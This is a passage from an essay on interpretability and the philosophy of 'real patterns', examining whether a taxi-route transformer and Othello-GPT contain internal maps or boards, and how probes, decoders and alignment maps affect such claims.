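The same study gives a more extreme example from astronomy. A network trained on simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a planet's mass. Orbits can be predicted without forces, as Kepler's accurate descriptions of them show. A description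 that fits a network's current behaviour very well can still be a poor guide to what the network will do on the next task.

### The streets inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the activations of the random-walk taxi network, which has 48 layers with 1,600 activations each. For every intersection, they averaged the activations over rides that passed through it and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection a direction in the space of activations. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the network's activations. At the 18th layer, this correctly identified 99.6% of intersections in at least 90% of cases. Comparing averages is a very simple way to decode activations, so little of this accuracy can come from the decoder itself.

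The researchers tested whether the network uses these directions by "teleporting" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one turn south of its goal, and intersection T is one turn west of the goal. The researchers subtracted the direction for X from the activations at the 11th layer and added the direction for T. If the network uses the encoded position, it should now choose east instead of north. The edit worked in more than half the scenes for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test, and it worked in 93.0% of a smaller set of 200 scenes. The network never chose the target turn without an edit, and it chose that turn only 8.0% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections.

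A map must record how places connect as well as which places exist. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a turn to make, and measured which intersection's direction grew most at the next step. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct neighbour came first for 76.6% of streets and was in the top five for 93.3%. Probes trained to predict the next intersection from the current activations were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. The evidence for streets is therefore good but weaker than the evidence for intersections, so the researchers' description of the map as "highly faithful" fits the intersections better.

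The map lies in how the network's directions for places relate to one another and to the turns. It is not laid out anywhere like a picture, and on any one ride the network activates the directions for the places the taxi passes. The map is also separate from whatever steers the taxi towards its goal. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the activations that encodes the compass bearing of the destination. When they removed this plane, at least 99.5% of turns remained legal, but the share of distant goals the taxi reached fell from 94% to 23%.

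Behaviour and activations both point to a poor map in the two networks trained on shortest routes. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in these networks met the standard that 99.6% met in the random-walk network. How poor the maps are is less certain, because Vafa and colleagues' linear probes had located the taxi in over 90% of cases in both networks. The two research groups used different decoders, and differences in the test rides may also matter.

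### How a good map leads to illegal turns

A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to each other, but the network has to encode thousands of intersections. It stores them in superposition, so their directions overlap. In fact, 90% of the variation among intersections lies in just 244 dimensions. An intersection's direction is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's. At that angle, a signal of strength 100 for one intersection also registers as a signal of about 67 for the other.

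The overlap is usually harmless because the correct intersection has the strongest signal. But late in a long ride, with the goal still far away, that signal weakens while unrelated activity grows. Another intersection may then have the strongest signal, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but illegal where the taxi is. Whether or not one calls this misrepresentation, the error is about the taxi's position, and the streets in the map are unchanged.

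Which intersections overlap also matters. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns and found that 91% of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Most mix-ups therefore involve intersections with the same legal turns, so the next turn is still legal. The network can then recover, because it computes its position largely from its earlier records of position. When the researchers erased these records from the earlier steps of rides about 30 turns long, decoding accuracy fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

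This grouping resembles what Vafa and colleagues found in 2025, but it supports a different conclusion. A network that gives similar answers for two positions with the same legal moves may have failed to distinguish them, or it may have distinguished them but stored them close together, as the taxi network does. Early in the training of a smaller version of that network, its directions showed which turns were legal before they reliably separated intersections, and most of the grouping remained once the intersections were distinct. Nobody has yet done the same analysis on the Othello networks from the 2025 study, so their grouping could still be a loss of information.

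Position errors also help to explain the tangled map. The rides used to build it were unusually hard, with goals typically 32 turns from the start, compared with 9 in training. In a new set of such rides, Beckmann and colleagues found that 8.5% left the street network. States at least 60 turns into a ride and 20 from the goal made up 5.4% of the total but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns. Clearing the stray activity from the position signal reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Position errors could also explain the flyovers in the rebuilt map. If the network represents its position wrongly and continues as though from another corner, a procedure that looks for the best fit to the later turns may well draw a street to that corner.

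Their most direct challenge to the earlier verdict concerns the compression test. They decoded the network's position at the end of both routes in 146 pairs and got the correct shared intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures therefore arose later, on the way to the destination, and not because the network took one corner for two. To check this, the researchers kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination. The score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four turns away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 turns away. Both routes still decoded correctly in 99.8% of cases.

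Rare failures can also produce a low score. In the furthest group, the continuations were typically 85 turns long, so a pair had to pass at about 2,550 turns in a row. If failures were independent, a failure rate of 7 in 10,000 turns would be enough to lower the score to 0.167.

Finally, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every turn. This raised the compression score from 0.524 in their run of the test to 0.691, and the share of hard rides that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%. This is good evidence that the network can use the map when it has its position right. But the researchers had to supply the true position, and almost a third of the pairs still failed, so position errors explain part of the low score but perhaps not all of it.

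Beckmann and colleagues suggest that researchers study a network's "world modeling", the set of abilities by which it represents its surroundings and uses those representations, instead of asking whether it has a world model. A comparison between networks supports this suggestion. A network with 384 activations per layer had an internal map about as good as that of a network with 1,600, but it lost its place a third as often, and 96.7% of its hard rides stayed on real streets.

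### Noisy routes and an orderly interior

Someone who accepts Dennett's test doesn't have to choose between the two research groups. The routes alone are enough to give Manhattan a pass.

A map saves roughly 1.8 bits per turn. Without one, recording a turn takes up to 3 bits, because there are eight directions. With one, recording which of the available exits the taxi took needs about 1.1 bits, plus about 0.1 for exceptions if one turn in a hundred is illegal. Recording the map itself takes about 156,000 bits: 8 for each intersection, to show which directions are open, and 12.2 for each street, to show where it leads. The total saving exceeds this after about 87,000 turns, and the 6,400 routes behind the tangled map contain far more than that. A better method without a map could use the fact that some directions are more common than others, which would reduce the saving per turn and increase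 the number of turns needed to offset the map's length.

The tangled map does worse by this standard than it seems to. Adding a nonexistent street takes about 27 bits to specify its two ends and its direction, while listing one illegal turn as an exception takes about 9. An invented street therefore shortens the description only if the network's routes use it three times or more. For illegal turns that occur only once or twice, the real map of Manhattan with a list of exceptions is the better description.

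Vafa and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they applied a stricter standard. By their definition, a network recovers a map only if the routes it treats as possible are exactly the ones the map allows. That is a sensible requirement for software that has to give directions, but Dennett never required anything like it of beliefs, and in his example Jones made money on a pattern with 33% noise.

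Dennett's example of the bettors also applies to the network's errors. Vafa and colleagues had already shown, by comparison with random relabelling, that these errors were not simply random. Beckmann and colleagues, like Brown, found order in what a coarser description leaves as noise. They can say that an illegal turn is more likely late in a ride and far from the goal, and that the turn will often be legal at some other intersection whose direction is active. To say this, they had to look beyond the routes and examine the mechanism. In Dennett's terms, they moved to the design stance, which he considers more reliable than the intentional stance when the two disagree. So on his view, evidence from inside the network should carry more weight in predicting what the network will do next.

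The 94 failed pairs with perfectly decoded positions suggest, as Fodor held, that the pattern is less noisy inside the network, but the two tests are not equally demanding. Decoding is tested once per route, while the compression test requires thousands of correct turns. Measured turn by turn, the network's behaviour is also correct about 99% of the time. When the behaviour does go wrong, the activations are usually disordered too, since a wrong intersection has the strongest signal in more than half of the illegal turns. The relation between places and streets stays clean, but the running record of the taxi's position does not.

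The case is still a problem for the view that the pattern lies in behaviour alone. If the position signal became so weak that the network's turns were no better than chance, the routes would contain no trace of Manhattan, like Dennett's frame with 50% noise. But the activations would still contain the directions for the intersections, and strengthening the signal would bring the legal turns back. Describing the network as containing a map would still compress the data, provided the data included activations and the results of edits. Ladyman and Ross's version of the test handles this more easily than Dennett's, because it requires a pattern to support calculations about cases nobody has observed. It seems best to say that there are two patterns, one in the routes and one in the activations, and that the second explains most of the first.

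### In the language or in the head

Linguists have had a similar argument about grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, treat notions such as "subject" and "agreement" as real patterns in Dennett's sense. On this view, the notions are real because they help predict the sentences that people and language models produce, even if no part of a brain or network corresponds to them.

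Finding such a pattern in behaviour requires careful comparisons. Futrell and Mahowald point out that GPT-2, an early language model, gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and the sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. The effect of grammar becomes visible when researchers hold everything else constant, for example by comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Moving the taxi's destination while keeping the routes fixed is the same kind of experiment, whereas a raw failure rate depends on both the quality of the map and the length of the trip.

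Nefdt argued in *Language, Science, and Structure* that languages themselves are real patterns. In a later commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, he and Ladyman asked whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. They also suspected that the article had Dennett's idea backwards. In the Game of Life, a simple rule produces complicated higher-level patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe a messy brain or network with a simple higher-level theory.

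Any set of legal routes through Manhattan follows the pattern of the street plan, no matter who or what produced them. The taxi network's routes may therefore show this pattern only because the network reproduces a fact about the city, just as the grammar in a language model's output may be a fact about English. Showing that the pattern is also in the network requires evidence like the teleporting edits.

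In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having had the thought, so probably nothing in the head regularly corresponds to that belief. Yet the belief helps to predict what they will say. Futrell and Mahowald argue that a pattern can be "genuinely explanatory, not just a convenient fiction" without matching any single mechanism.

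In a commentary printed with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Raphaël Millière argues that they concede too much, because "real pattern" is a very liberal notion that many statistical regularities would satisfy. A grammar, as traditionally understood, also specifies how to build and transform structures step by step. Millière wants to treat algorithms as a special class of real patterns, and he describes a way to test for them. Researchers state a candidate algorithm in terms of variables, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. They run the network on two sentences that differ in that variable and copy the relevant part of the activations from one run into the other. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts.

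With enough ingenuity, one can match the states of any network to the steps of any algorithm. Millière therefore adds two requirements: the matching must be simple, and the algorithm must also predict how the network behaves under new interventions and on inputs unlike its training data.

The taxi network shows how demanding the second restriction is. An obvious candidate algorithm is to find the current intersection, look up its exits, and prefer one that leads towards the goal. This predicts the effects of the teleporting edits well, but it predicts no illegal turns on long rides, and the network makes them. Strictly speaking, the network implements something messier, in which many signals for position overlap and the strongest usually prevails. That account predicts the failures better, but it is much longer and no longer looks like a procedure a person would write down for driving across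 town. Jones would keep the simple algorithm and accept its errors, while Brown would accept the longer account to get better predictions.

Futrell and Mahowald expect most cases to turn out like this. They doubt that interpretability research will give clean answers about which algorithm is the real one, and they point out that anyone who insists on a circuit that implements a function exactly won't find one in a brain either. They also warn that an overly flexible method of interpretation can find structure that isn't there. The averages that Beckmann and colleagues used to locate the taxi are less open to that suspicion than most methods, while the probes they trained to find the streets are somewhat more open to it.

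## How much of the pattern the decoder supplies

We need a decoder to see a board in a list of activations, and with a powerful enough decoder we can find one almost anywhere. Dennett's frames of dots raised the same problem, because replacing a whole frame with one letter only moved the information into the receiver's codebook. A probe is also a codebook, so to apply Dennett's test fairly to activations, we have to add the length of the probe to the length of the message.

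### What the rules of Othello save

It helps to do the sum first for a record of moves, which needs no decoder. Suppose someone has to send complete Othello games of 60 moves each to a receiver who knows nothing about the game. Each move is one of 60 squares, so a game costs

$$60 \times \log_2 60 \approx 354 \text{ bits.}$$

A receiver who knows the rules can replay the discs and list the legal moves at each turn. If there are about ten of them, the sender only has to pick out one in ten:

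$$60 \times \log_2 10 \approx 199 \text{ bits.}$$

The rules therefore save about 155 bits per game, or slightly more, since fewer than ten squares are empty in the last nine turns. If a program for listing the legal moves takes 500 characters of 8 bits each, or 4,000 bits, the total saving exceeds the program's length after 26 games. A program ten times as long would require 258 games, far fewer than the 20 million that the synthetic version of Othello-GPT learned from.

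But much of this saving doesn't depend on a board. Nobody can play on the same square twice, and a receiver who knows only that can cross off each square after its move. A game then takes $\log_2(60!)$, or about 272 bits. This one-line rule accounts for 82 of the 155 bits saved, which leaves 73 for everything that depends on lines and flips. Compared with this code, the 4,000-bit program takes 55 games to save more bits than its own length.

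The result is almost the same for games that the network generates. If the network makes an illegal move once in 10,000 turns, listing the exceptions adds less than a tenth of a bit per game. The board is therefore a real pattern in the network's moves, and describing it takes very few bits. For the activations, the number of bits needed depends on the probe.

### Probes that learn random labels

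Researchers studying language models encountered this problem before anyone trained a network on Othello. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The probe's accuracy may then reflect what it has learned rather than how the network organises information.

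To measure how much a probe contributes to its own accuracy, Hewitt and Liang gave probes a second, meaningless task as a control. The real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have organised its activations around these random labels, so a probe has to memorise which word has which. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

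| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was far better at learning randomly assigned labels. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

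*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, still presents selectivity as the way to check a probe's capacity. But a high score on random labels can be hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.48% on such labels, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the study suggested otherwise. The study therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for accuracy on random labels. One reason is that each random label depends on the word it is assigned to, and the activations contain information about which word that is.

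The difficulty is obvious in Othello. If we gave each of the 60 possible moves a random label, even a linear probe could probably learn all 60 labels. Its selectivity would then be about zero, but that would not be a reason to distrust the board state it decodes.

A more suitable control for games is to pair each sequence with the states of a different sequence. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for networks trained on three small tasks: tracking whether a count is odd or even, tracking nested brackets, and tracking the order of three objects. The control probes were only as accurate as guessing from position in the sequence, at about 50%, 24% and 18%. The real probes were almost perfect on the first two tasks and at least 93.8% accurate on the third. However, shuffling the states this way leaves no rule that a probe could learn and apply to new sequences, so this control is easier to pass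 than Hewitt and Liang's.

### Charging for the weights

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure much closer to Dennett's. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's activations $x_i$, but only Alice has the labels $y_i$. She can send Bob a probe with weights $\theta$ and then whatever corrections he needs to recover the labels exactly. The total cost is

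$$L = L_{\text{weights}}(\theta) - \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A confident and correct probe makes the second term small, but Alice has to pay for every weight that makes it so.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's lowest layer, where each word has the same list of numbers in every context, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%). Accuracy alone would suggest that the activations encode the random labels better, but sending those labels took 267,000 bits, compared with 163,000 for the parts of speech. The method also removes units the probe doesn't need. It kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for parts of speech, and 214 and 137 for random labels.

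They also used a code in which Alice never sends the probe's weights. She sends a few labels, she and the receiver train identical probes on them, and she uses her probe to compress the next batch. After each batch, both retrain on all the labels sent so far. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, the probe becomes accurate early and the remaining labels take few bits to send. The two codes gave similar results, even though the length of one depends on the size of the probe and the length of the other on the number of examples it needs.

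### Black and white, mine and yours

The original Othello probes did poorly when linear and well when nonlinear, which is a reason to suspect that the decoder supplied some of the pattern. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg kept the same network but trained a probe to tell discs of the player to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"), rather than black discs from white ones.

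| Method | Worst layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, untrained network | 33.9% | 37.0% |
| Commonest state of each square at each turn, without activations | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The figure for the untrained network is a poor baseline. It is well below the 61.8% that anyone could get without looking at the activations, so it probably reflects a badly fitted probe as well as the lack of a board representation. Comparing the two linear probes is much more informative because they are the same size and read the same activations.

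The linear probe does worse because it can't reverse a weight depending on whose turn it is. Suppose the activations contain a direction that is positive when the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move and negative when it belongs to the opponent. A positive value then means black on black's turns and white on white's turns, so over a whole game a linear probe can't use this direction to determine colour. It can still identify empty squares, which make up about 47% of the board on average. Random guesses on the other 53% would bring its accuracy to about 73%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining the direction with information about whose turn it is.

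We can now count the bits needed to describe each probe's weights. A linear probe for the whole board has 512 × 64 × 3 = 98,304 weights. We assume the nonlinear probe has 128 hidden units for each square, which gives it about 4.2 million weights. We also assume that each weight takes 8 bits, and that correcting a misread square requires specifying where it is and which of the other two states is right. For a probe with error rate $e$, the corrections take $64 \times (H(e) + e)$ bits per board, where $H$ is the binary entropy used for the dot frames. Without a probe, describing a board takes $64 \times \log_2 3$, or about 101 bits.

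| Probe | Cost of weights (million bits) | Corrections per board (bits) | Total for 10,000 games (million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 101 | 60.9 |
| Linear, black/white | 0.8 | 68 | 41.5 |
| Nonlinear, black/white | 33.8 | 7 | 38.1 |
| Linear, mine/yours | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |

The nonlinear probe is much more accurate than the black-and-white linear probe, but over 10,000 games its net saving is very small, because its weights take up most of the bits that its accuracy saves. The mine-and-yours probe needs about 133 games to save as many bits as its weights take up, and the nonlinear probe needs nearly 6,000. These figures overstate the bits needed for both kinds of probe, since a more efficient code, like Voita and Titov's, uses fewer bits for weights that needn't be precise. A different number of hidden units would also change the middle rows. But no plausible choice would make the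 nonlinear probe take fewer bits in total than the mine-and-yours probe, which is both smaller and more accurate.

A probe can easily save more bits than it takes to describe its weights. Li, Hopkins and colleagues' linear probes got about 73% of squares right on an untrained network, and a probe that accurate would save more than that given enough boards. The evidence for a board in the trained network is how much shorter the best description is than its rivals.

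### Who chooses the vocabulary

Researchers chose both sets of labels, and someone who had tried only black and white would have reported that Othello-GPT has no linear representation of the board. Switching to mine and yours sorts the positions into different groups, so the probe needs different weights, and a small probe succeeds only with mine and yours. Renaming the three outputs 0, 1 and 2, by contrast, would leave every weight as it was. The researchers' role in choosing labels therefore supports Egan's view that the labels belong to a commentary for people who know the game less than it may seem to, because the network determines how large a probe each set of labels needs.

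Evidence besides probe accuracy also favours "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier moves, that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. They also replaced Li, Hopkins and colleagues' step-by-step edits with a much simpler method, adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer. Flipping a disc with this method left an average of 0.10 errors per position, against 0.12 for the older method, and erasing a disc left 0.02, against 0.11. Even in late positions, where the network often computes its moves before it has finished computing the board, edits left only 0.112 errors.

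*Computation in Context* (2024) draws a similar distinction for physical systems in general. A system carries out a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, a way of treating its physical states as computational ones, but the choice of scheme need not be arbitrary. In Othello-GPT, one scheme is preferable because it gives short probes and simple edits.

The network also encodes more than the state of the 64 squares. Linear probes could tell which discs had just flipped, scoring up to 97 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for how rare flips are. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the network's predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. The average error against that alternative board fell from 1.686 to 0.486. Describing a position doesn't require a separate record of flips, and the researchers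 found one because they thought to look for it. There may be other useful variables that nobody has tried.

### A definition that limits the decoder

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, build a limit on the decoder into their definition of a world model. They treat the network's input as an observation of some world. In Othello, the world $W$ is the game in progress, and an observation function $\alpha$ turns it into a list of moves. The early layers, $f_1$, turn the moves into activations $Z$, and the later layers, $f_2$, turn those into a prediction. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are simple functions $g$ and $\varphi_1$ such that

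$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

for each state $w$ of the world. Here $g$ is the probe, and $\varphi_1$ is the step from the game to a description of the board. We should get the same board whether we take it directly from the game or go through the moves and the activations. In practice the two only have to match approximately.

Without a restriction to simple functions, the definition would be empty, because any function of the activations would count as a probe and we could define the "world model" as its output. A very complex $g$ would show only that the input contained the information and that the early layers hadn't destroyed it. Researchers usually require $g$ to be linear. For $\varphi_1$, when the world is too messy to describe mathematically, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only that people can understand the function, and they admit that this is vague.

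A model can pass this test for uninteresting reasons, so they add further conditions:

- The model is *learned* if no comparably simple function reads it directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no comparably simple function reads it from the output.
- It is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it, in the sense that one can predict that aspect from $M$ alone.

Othello-GPT does well on all of the definition's conditions. A linear function of the moves can't carry out flips, so the network must compute something. The output doesn't determine the board, because many boards allow the same legal moves. Edits to the network's representation of the board also change the moves it predicts, as the rules require. Perfect play would not be enough to satisfy the definition, since a lookup table could play a small game perfectly without containing anything worth calling a model. The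 standard that Vafa and colleagues applied to the taxi routes, by contrast, concerned only behaviour.

### Geography that is already in the words

The condition that a model be learned is much harder to meet for maps in language models than for the Othello board. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that language models contain linear representations of where places are and when things happened. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that data on which words appear near each other already contains a rough linear map of many features of the world, including geography. They conclude that showing the language models' map is learned in their sense would take more work.

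*World Properties without World Models* (2026) measured how good the rough map is. It used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. A linear probe on one set, GloVe, accounted for 48% of the variation in latitude and 55% in longitude among 5,984 places held back for testing. With another set, built from Wikipedia, the figures were 61% and 66%. The median error was still about 2,900 kilometres, roughly the distance from London to Ankara. Many ordinary words correlated with a place's latitude or longitude, by up to 0.45, even though they don't state coordinates.

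*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why the maps take the shape they do. It starts from a table of how much more often pairs of words occur together than chance would predict. If this excess depends mainly on how close two months are in the calendar, the months' vectors form a circle. Places form a curved sheet for a similar reason. The paper proves this for simple word vectors and finds the same shapes in large language models, where linear probes can easily read off coordinates and dates.

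Text can also encode the geography of an imaginary place. According to the title of a 2012 article by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth.

The condition needs to be applied carefully here, because the co-occurrences are in the training text as a whole, while the input at any moment may be just a name such as "Cairo". A linear function of bare names could store the coordinates of every place in its own training set, but it could not locate a new one. It is therefore better to compare a probe on the language model with a probe on static vectors, testing both on new places. Only the difference in their accuracy counts as something the model's layers have added. It is also doubtful whether the map is emergent. A language model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, including the names of countries, and a linear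 function of those probabilities might well recover a rough location.

This makes the map weaker evidence of a world model than the Othello board, but the map is still a real pattern. Words for neighbouring places occur together partly because the places are close, so the places' actual locations help produce the pattern. But people put most of the pattern into the text when they wrote, and very simple processing can recover much of it.

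### Any network, any algorithm

Interventions can resolve these worries only if we restrict the decoder, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Without that restriction, a probe that has merely memorised the answers could still be used to control the network.

Sutter and colleagues studied the kind of test that Millière proposed for algorithms, in which researchers copy the part of the activations that corresponds to one of the algorithm's variables from one run into another. To find that part, researchers first transform the activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map. They then make the swap and transform the result back. Researchers usually require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible function and proved that, under a few further assumptions, every algorithm for a task then passes the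 test on every network that performs the task.

The most important of these assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations, and that at every layer some activations lead to each possible output. Together they roughly explain why the theorem is true. Since each input has its own activations, the map can assign each one whatever value of the variable the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination of values back into activations, and these can be any that happen to lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The edit then works because the map, in effect, already contains the answer. The theorem suggests that some map would make Othello-GPT an implementation of a program that never represents a board, provided the program chose the same moves.

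Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". They tested an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. With a powerful nonlinear map, the algorithm passed perfectly on language models with random weights. They also followed a model with 410 million weights through its training. The model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer map gave almost perfect results at every stage, including before training. With a linear map, the results improved roughly in line with the model's own performance.

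Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear map was right and the nonlinear one wrong, but say they can't justify it formally. Allowing any map makes success meaningless, but some networks store information nonlinearly, so banning nonlinear maps would miss real structure. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

One of their further experiments suggests a partial answer. The nonlinear map no longer worked well when the test sentences used different names from the sentences used to fit it. It could control the network's answers about particular people but captured nothing general about word order. The Othello edits look much better by this standard. They worked on boards that no legal game can reach, and in Nanda and colleagues' version they added fixed directions, which leaves little room for storing answers.

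### Cheap implementation and good explanation

Philosophers had argued about a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle claimed that on a simple enough account of computation, almost any physical object computes almost anything, because we can always match its successive states to the steps of a program. A common reply was that the match must also be causal, so that changing a state would have the effect the program specifies. Sutter and colleagues' theorem seems to defeat that reply.

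Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and keep the definition. In their view, a network implements every algorithm that some alignment map can fit to it, because the map would in principle give perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every true statement of this kind explains much, because an explanation should also help us predict what the system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training.

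Their main example is a child who sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the relation within one pair (same or different) matches the relation within the other. Suppose the child succeeds with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements. We should then expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state that we took to mean "same" meant at most "same facial expression". Similarly, a language model that correctly classifies whether a price lies between two numbers should do so in Turkish lira as well as in dollars. A mapping that follows how the system really works often gives us reason to expect such success on new inputs, but an artificial mapping fitted to one set of inputs does not.

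Geiger and colleagues suggest that the right restriction on mappings may differ between brains and networks, and between tasks, so they don't insist that good mappings are always linear. They also connect explanation with compression. People look for short, general algorithms when they explain how someone solves a problem, and there is evidence that networks which generalise well have found compact solutions. If so, a short description is more likely to match what the network has learned.

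They also argue that a realist can say a network misrepresents something only by preferring a simpler description of the network to a more accurate one. Suppose a network almost always follows the simple algorithm for comparing pairs, but treats one particular pair of different pictures as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair. But a second algorithm, identical except for a built-in exception for that pair, fits the network perfectly, and judged against that algorithm the network has made no mistake.

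Othello-GPT sometimes makes illegal moves. A long list of exactly what it does after every sequence of moves is more accurate than "It plays Othello, with occasional errors", but only the shorter description counts the illegal moves as errors. Choosing the shorter description means siding with Jones over Brown in Dennett's example, and Dennett left that choice to people's needs. A realist who holds that the network is wrong regardless of anyone's needs would have to find another reason to prefer the simpler description, such as selection during training.

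### Millhouse's criterion

Tyler Millhouse treats a pattern as less real the more complex the interpretation it requires. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where he worked on the idea, compressibility alone isn't a sufficient measure, because scientists often have to interpret their data before there is anything to compress. As an example of a pattern that isn't there, Millhouse cites researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with taking another's social perspective. They did this to warn colleagues how easily processing can put a pattern into the data.

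Millhouse had given a formal version of the idea for computers in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019). An interpretation consists of two functions. One maps the physical system's states to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to ways of acting on the system. Together they must preserve facts about what would happen under different conditions. Among interpretations that meet this requirement, the best has the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes the interpretation.

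For Othello-GPT, the two functions correspond closely to a probe and a way of editing the activations. The mine-and-yours board scores well because a small linear probe can decode it and adding a direction to the activations changes it. A board that needed a large nonlinear probe would be less real by this standard, and one that appeared only through an eight-layer map fitted to a random network would be barely real. The criterion lets nonlinear structure count as real if its decoder is short. It doesn't require a sharp line between permitted and forbidden decoders, so it avoids one half of Sutter and colleagues' dilemma.

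McAllister would probably reply that an interpretation's shortness is still only a fact about descriptions. This objection is weaker here than for measurements of the sea surface, because researchers can edit a network and check whether the simpler interpretation also predicts the results. As with Dennett's test, someone may always find a shorter description, so sums like the one for the probes give only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one.

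The answer also depends on what the receiver already has. If Bob has a copy of the network, Alice needn't send any weights. She can send a short program that generates Othello games, works out the true boards and trains a probe on the activations. That program might take a few thousand bits, and hardly any more for a nonlinear probe than for a linear one. The total would then be almost the same for a natural reading as for a forced one. Voita and Titov's method of sending labels in batches avoids this if Bob has no other source of true boards, because the total includes the bits for every label he needs before his probe becomes accurate.

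## Whether rival descriptions of the same network can be equally good

A short decoder is a good reason to accept the board as a description of Othello-GPT, but another description might be just as good. Dennett thought that two theories of Ella's beliefs could conflict and both describe real patterns, while Churchland expected a better low-level description to replace talk of beliefs altogether. Othello-GPT is convenient for testing both ideas because researchers have written a low-level description of it. On this description, the network works out a position using a large collection of local rules rather than a general procedure.

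### A bag of heuristics

Individual neurons carry out the rules. After attention has brought in information from earlier moves, each layer of Othello-GPT passes its activations to 2,048 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations, and if the sum is high enough, the neuron fires and adds a contribution to the activations. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) tried to work out what makes particular neurons fire, and what those neurons change when they do, in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*.

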